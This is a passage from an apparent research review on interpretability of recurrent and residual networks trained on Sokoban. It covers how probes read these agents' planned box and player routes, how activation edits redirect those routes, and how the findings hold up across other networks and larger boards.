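The brackets give one standard deviation over five sets of random vectors. In most rows it is about as large as the average or larger, so some random vectors must have sent the agent the long way quite often and others hardly ever. With the trained probes, the results varied by less than three points. The researchers made each set of 200 levels by reflecting and rotating 25 designs to get eight versions of each, so the evidence is narrower than it would be with 200 separate designs.

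The player's path is easier to change than a box's route, perhaps because the player can usually turn back, while a pushed box often can't be moved back. Taufeeque and colleagues found the opposite in their own agent, where edits with the player-direction probe had little effect. But they edited moves throughout ordinary hard levels, including moves that push a box, whereas in the Agent-Shortcut levels the player has a long walk before it reaches any box.

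Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits on the short route at every step until the end of the episode. The edit that starts the long route lasted only until the box left its square or the player stepped onto the path. After that, the network had to maintain the long route itself, but the short one remained suppressed. A success therefore shows that the agent can be kept on a worse route while the better one is suppressed.

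When the team left out the "never" edits and kept only the direction at the start of the long way, the intervention worked less often. The drop was much larger for the player's path than for the box's route, so one well-placed direction accounted for much of the effect on boxes. They suggest that the agent plans its own path mostly by avoiding certain squares and plans box routes more by extending them. The extension kernels in the other agent would produce a box route that grows from a single mark. Pushing the box along the long route also changes its position, and the short route may no longer be the shorter one from there. Some of the agent's commitment may therefore come from the position on the board rather than from its activations.

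Success fell when the researchers scaled the vectors too low or too high. Marking two or three squares of the longer route instead of one helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong. The researchers think strong edits push the activations too far from those that occurred in training.

### Edits on hard levels

It is easy to change an agent's route in levels built to offer two. The success rates given earlier for edits with the box-direction probe, 49.3% on average and 82.5% in the best case, come from Boxoban's hard levels, where most alternatives are bad. Taufeeque and colleagues took about 8,000 positions from those levels and tried all three other directions in each.

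These two figures are roughly consistent. If each edit succeeded independently with probability 49.3%, at least one of three would succeed in 87% of positions (1 − 0.507³). The observed 82.5% is a little lower, partly because it excludes edits that caused deadlocks. In about one position in six, no alternative direction worked.

Edits tended to fail when they would have trapped a box and lost the level. For instance, the agent would not push a box against a wall if it later needed to get the box off that wall to reach a target. An edit on the box's own square strengthens one direction there, but the marks on surrounding squares still belong to the old plan and can counteract the edit.

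Committing to a box's direction is different from committing to an order of boxes. The team also trained probes to predict which box the agent will push next and which target it will fill next. These had F1 scores of 74.2% and 54.3%, but edits made with them changed the agent's behaviour in only about 5% of cases on average. In later work, the researchers note that the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first, but they can't yet explain how it decides to switch. A box's route can evidently survive an interruption, so the first push doesn't commit the agent to finishing it at once.

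### What happens when the editing stops

When the researchers steered the agent onto a worse plan and then stopped editing, it usually found a better one and followed that, as in the nearly empty level described earlier. But in the level with two equally good walks, the effect of an edit on the first step lasted. An edited plan seems to last only if nothing on the board favours another one.

When the agent returns to a better plan, its moves don't show whether the network kept the better route underneath the edited one or rebuilt it after the edits, because rebuilding is fast. On an 8×8 board, the network could build a whole route between the last edit and the next move, or within a step or two of that move.

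We might also expect something in between, because the box has moved by the time the edits stop, so a route stored at the start of the episode no longer begins where the box is. The squares near the target could still have their old marks, but the network would have to find at least the first few pushes again.

The edits also make the result harder to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues changed activations only at the current square of the box, the target or the player, and they point out that activations elsewhere still contained contradictory information. The better route may have survived only because the edits didn't erase it, in which case its survival would be weak evidence that the agent keeps rival routes without edits.

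One way to separate the two would be to stop the edits and, in the same tick, erase what the path channels have stored, as the team did in its erasure test. If the agent returned to the better route just as quickly, it must have rebuilt that route. If it returned later or not at all, it had been relying on the stored marks.

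## Other networks and ordinary levels

Most of what researchers know about competing routes comes from one trained network and a few hand-designed levels. Another network might have learned a different method, and competing routes might be rare on ordinary levels. The two teams have done much more to test other networks than to look for competing routes on ordinary levels.

### Four more networks of the same design

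Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design can end up with different solutions. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from different random weights.

This time they labelled the channels with a program. It labelled a channel only if the channel predicted the agent's pushes or moves in one direction with an area under the ROC curve (the score used earlier) above 95%. If the channel predicted moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, the program classed it as long-term.

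| Network | Box-movement channels | Player-movement channels | Long-term channels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 5 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 5 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 5 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 5 |

The counts are similar, but the method is imprecise. It identified 31 box-movement channels in the main network, where the team had found 20 by hand, and its labels for the box and player channels matched the team's with an F1 score of only 73.7%. Some of the extra channels may belong to the combined group, because a channel that marks two directions can still predict one of them well.

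All four networks also have extension kernels. When the team averaged the kernels within each network, the largest weights lay in the direction a route grows, both forwards and backwards. This comparison covers the kernels for straight stretches but not for turns.

The evidence for winner-takes-all inhibition is less uniform. According to the paper's text, "most" of the networks have the pattern, but according to a caption they all do. The text's definition also includes networks in which the connections between directions are merely weaker than a direction's connection to itself. That could change the outcome of a contest. In the made-up example of two competing directions, suppose each direction strengthened the other by a factor of 0.1 instead of weakening it by 0.5. Both would reach full strength and stay there, so the network would keep two routes out of the same box. The team reports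 no runs of the four other networks on the level with two equal routes or on the backtracking level, so any prediction of their behavior there is a guess from their weights.

### Different numbers of layers and ticks

Both teams also trained DRC agents of other sizes. The last column of the table shows how much the share of medium levels solved rises when the agent first takes five thinking steps (Bush and colleagues) or six (Taufeeque and colleagues).

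| Agent | Team | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Gain from thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | 99.3% | 4.7 points |
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | 2 billion | 89.4% | 5.8 points |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 94.2% | 5.3 points |
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 100 million | 84.9% | 0.8 points |

DRC(1,1) has one layer and runs it once per move, so a mark can travel only one square per step, compared with nine in DRC(3,3). Its routes should therefore take several moves to form. This fits a 2024 result from Taufeeque and colleagues, whose box-direction probe predicted the agent's next few pushes well and distant pushes much less well. The agent also paces, but six thinking steps removed only about 60% of its early cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). With DRC(3,3), levels that need more thinking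 steps tend to have longer solutions, but the team saw no such trend with DRC(1,1), which suggests that extra time corrects its short-sighted moves without letting it plan much further. These results call for caution because the team's DRC(1,1) agents did not reproduce the learning curve that Guez and colleagues published in 2019, and their scores swung widely during training.

DRC(1,1) could be useful for finding rival routes because it updates only once per step. Recording its state at each step would capture every update, so a competition that lasts four ticks in DRC(3,3) might last four moves in DRC(1,1). Neither team reports looking for rival routes there.

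DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) each perform nine convolutions per step, as DRC(3,3) does, but arrange them differently. Bush and colleagues could read box routes from both networks, and their edits with probes redirected both agents. In DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick, box routes were clearly readable only in layers 6 to 8. The probe was somewhat more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits meant to send a box along a longer route worked much better in layer 6. The researchers suggest that the agent represents its box routes in several layers but changes them in only one. If so, a probe on layer 8 would mostly show the route already selected in layer 6, and could miss a rival route that the network had represented earlier.

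The 0.8-point gain for DRC(1,9) is tiny, only eight levels if the team used 1,000 medium levels, as it did for its main agent. The plan that the probe decoded from this agent still improved over 45 extra ticks, so plans can improve on average without the agent solving many more levels.

### Networks without memory

A ResNet (residual network) is a deep stack of convolutional blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. It has no memory, so it must compute its plan anew from each image of the board. Both teams trained one on Sokoban.

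The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues is inconsistent about which of its findings hold for their ResNet. In the introduction, they write that only Finding 3 (the agent paces to gain time) does. In the appendix on the ResNet experiments, they write that only Finding 1 (the network causally represents its plan) does. The appendix is almost certainly right because, as they also note there, a network without memory can't show the pacing behaviour.

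Under the team's definition, Finding 1 means that a simple classifier can read the plan and that changing the activations changes the plan to match. For the ResNet, the team reports only the first part. A probe on all nine blocks together reached an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted about 80% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Probes on single blocks improved over the first four blocks but reached at most 63.9%, so different blocks probably hold different parts of the plan. The plan did not improve from one step to the next.

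Bush and colleagues edited the activations of a different ResNet, with 24 blocks, to send the player or a box the long way round. The edits worked very well in the first block, though the researchers had to multiply the probe's vectors by four to get these results. Probes read the plan better from later blocks, but the researchers think the network forms a rough plan early and then refines it. An edit in the first block also has 23 more blocks in which to spread, which could explain part of its success.

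They also decoded the plan from each of the first ten blocks, at the opening step of four levels. In one level, the network first plans to push both left-hand boxes to the same target, then chooses another target for one of them a few blocks later. In another, it drops a route that the player can't carry out. DRC agents make the same kinds of revision over several ticks. By the tenth block, the plan was successful in two of the four levels.

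A ResNet can't carry a competing route from one step to the next, so any competition between routes has to finish within one pass through the blocks. We can't tell from the pictures whether that happens, because the conflict over a target involves two boxes, and a route that formed later could have replaced the infeasible one.

The DRC's size advantage over the network without recurrence in the 2019 comparison may have been much smaller than it looked. The 2019 paper listed about 53 million weights for the network without recurrence, but Guez and colleagues privately told Taufeeque and colleagues that some of the paper's weight counts were typographical errors, and this may be one of them. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained follows the 2019 design and has 3.07 million weights, while their DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million.

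Bush and colleagues tried one other game, Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a random maze while ghosts chase it. They report preliminary evidence that a DRC agent plans there too. The game has no boxes, so it doesn't test how box routes compete. It also takes place on a grid, which suits this kind of network, and the researchers leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

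### Designed levels and Boxoban levels

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues objected that Bush and colleagues had evaluated their probes on simple toy levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. The objection is fair for the edits and the pictures of growing routes, which all come from designed levels, but it is wrong about the probes' accuracy, which Bush and colleagues measured over 1,000 episodes on unfiltered Boxoban levels. A similar objection applies to the later work on path channels, because its evidence on rival routes also comes from designed levels.

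| Question | Designed levels | Boxoban levels |
|---|---|---|
| Do the path channels hold the plan? | examples | erasing and editing the channels |
| Can an edit redirect a box? | 200 levels with a short and a long route | about 8,000 positions from hard levels |
| Do negative values erase a failed route? | the 20×20 backtracking level | moments from 512 levels |
| Do two routes for one box coexist? | one level with two equal routes | no count |
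| Does inhibition remove the loser? | the same level, for one pair of directions | no direct test |

Neither team reports how often two routes for one box coexist on Boxoban levels. One could count this using the path channels, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not.

Near-ties may not be rare, because in open space a box whose target is in a different row and column always has two L-shaped routes of the same length, one starting horizontally and the other vertically. Walls, other boxes and the player's access rule out many of these routes on real levels, and nobody has worked out how many remain.

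The 2024 paper briefly mentions a probe that may be the nearest anyone has come to a test. The probe, trained on "possible box directions", was about 30% accurate. If "possible" means any direction the box could usefully take, the low accuracy is weak evidence that the network doesn't keep a general list of options for each box. But the paper doesn't define the labels, and a probe for every possible direction could fail even if the network held two good routes at once.

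For a proper count, one could take each box at every tick of the first two or three steps, read the short-term channels for all four directions, and trace each strong direction towards a target. This would show what share of boxes had two routes, how complete the second route was, and how long it lasted. The automatic labels would allow the same count on all five networks.

### Larger boards

The final part of a DRC agent accepts only one board size. To run the network on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a 135-parameter classifier that reads the next move from the top layer. The classifier chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium levels. Many of the disagreements must be harmless, because if every one caused failure and they occurred independently, the agent would complete a 30-move solution only about once in 1,800 attempts (0.779³⁰).

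With this change, they tested the network on public collections of Sokoban levels without retraining it. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit within 10×10, 38 of 203 with one side longer than that, and 64 of 484 with both sides longer. Size is only part of the difficulty. The network solved 74% of the 19 larger levels in one collection for beginners, but none of the 40 levels in another collection, all of which fit the training size.

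Zig-zag levels designed to isolate the effect of distance stay unsolved above a certain size, however many thinking steps the network gets. The marks along its routes fade with distance, so giving the routes more ticks to grow does not help. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 reduces the fading, but multiplying them by 1.4, which trapped the plan in a loop, also made the marks on other squares change rapidly and at random.

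A made-up rule shows why a small change in the weights can have such different effects. Suppose each new square gets a fixed fraction *r* of the strength of the square before it, up to a maximum of 1, and take *r* = 0.82 for the original network. Now suppose a wrong route has closed into a loop, so that every square in it supports the next, and that some obstacle subtracts 0.1 from each square at every update:

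$$p' = \min(1,\ r\,p - 0.1)$$

| Kernels multiplied by | *r* | Strength falls to a tenth after | Loop at full strength disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 12 squares | 6 updates |
| 1.2 | 0.98 | about 140 squares | 10 updates |
| 1.4 | 1.15 | never | never |

Once *r* is well above 1, the squares in the loop support each other by more than the obstacle takes away. The strength that carries a route across a large board then also keeps a bad route from being erased. In the real network, many kernels act at once and nobody has measured a single value of *r*, but the made-up numbers match the order of events. Routes first fade after 10 to 15 squares, then reach further but still fade on much larger boards, and finally stop responding to obstacles.

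A route can also fade out when it has no rival or obstacle. Most routes on an 8×8 board are short enough that this matters little.

### Behaviour without an explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues note that they studied only DRC networks and only Sokoban, and they expect that a different design, such as a transformer, might learn a different method. They also describe two habits of their agent that they can't explain.

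One is the switching between half-finished boxes mentioned earlier, which shortens the player's walk. In 2024 the team had noted that box directions alone leave out the order of the boxes and the player's path between them. How the boxes' routes fit together also matters on the level where their agent keeps pushing two boxes onto the same target. The team compares that failure to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planners that work through their goals one at a time, and reports that it is rare.

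The choice of route can also flip after small, irrelevant changes to a level, as in the cases described earlier. The choice may have been close to a tie, with two routes active and almost equally supported, or a different single route may have started to grow after the change. Reading the path channels at every tick on both the original and changed levels would distinguish these explanations, because in a near-tie the losing route should already be visible on the original level.
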